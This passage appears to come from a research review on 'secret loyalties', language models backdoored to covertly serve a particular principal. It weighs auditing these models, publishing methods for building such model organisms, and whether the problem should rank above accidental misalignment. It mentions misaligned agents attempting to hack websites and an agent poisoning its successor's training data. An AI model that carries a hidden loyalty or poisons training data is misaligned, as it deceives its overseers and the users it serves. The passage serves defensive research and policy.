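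Outside auditors could do some of this work. Formation Research, the small organisation behind Lamerton and Roger's experiment, says in *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* that it may eventually audit models for companies and governments. It plans first to spend six to twelve months building more models with secret loyalties and testing defences on them. To audit a frontier model well, it would need far more access than a chat window provides, and only the developer or a government can arrange that.

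### Should researchers publish loyal models?

Kwon and colleagues want researchers to share model organisms under standards for responsible disclosure. One reader of their agenda objected that the technology seemed "very dual use", meaning it could help attackers as well as defenders. A co-author agreed, but argued that defences need to mature before real attacks arrive and that the best way to develop them is to test them on artificial examples. The co-author suggested publishing studies of the model organisms without explaining how to make them.

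That compromise weakens the science. *How to train your model organism* found that some organisms are much easier to audit than others. If researchers withhold their training method, readers can't tell whether an audit failed because loyalties are hard to find in general or because this model showed unusually few signs of its loyalty. Other teams also can't properly replicate the result.

The risk also depends on who would use the information. Banerjee and Aarne rate states' technical capability as very high and terrorists' as moderate, and they identify public datasets as terrorists' main access route. A published method would probably add little to what a capable state can work out for itself. It could help a weaker attacker more, but not if the method requires control of fine-tuning and the attacker can only post on the web.

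Full publication seems reasonable for small models with harmless loyalties, such as a preference for an invented company. For a capable model with a broad loyalty, researchers should share the method only with people who need it to test defences.

### Should this come before accidental misalignment?

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that technical researchers should prioritise secret loyalties. It says that the threat is neglected and that defenders have a starting point because a loyalty must favour a particular principal. Formation Research also says that very few people work on the problem. It is recruiting for this work, so it has an interest in saying this, but many of the same names recur across the literature, which suggests it is right.

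The evidence is stronger for putting accidental misalignment first. Pistillo and colleagues point out that misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies, while nobody has publicly confirmed a planted loyalty in a deployed frontier model. Accidental misalignment also needs no attacker and could affect every developer at once. The threat from planted loyalties could still be large, but the lack of confirmed cases gives no reason to think so.

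Much of the work would help against both covert influence and accidental misalignment. Kane and colleagues' method found behaviours that researchers had planted and others that had arisen by accident. Data records would help against attackers, and could also help with accidental misalignment once AI agents build new models, because a misaligned agent could poison its successor's training data. It makes sense to fund these shared defences first.

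Unlike most of the remaining work, tests for loyalty to named principals do little to reveal other hidden goals. But they need fairly few resources, and a large developer could run them without taking much away from its other safety research.
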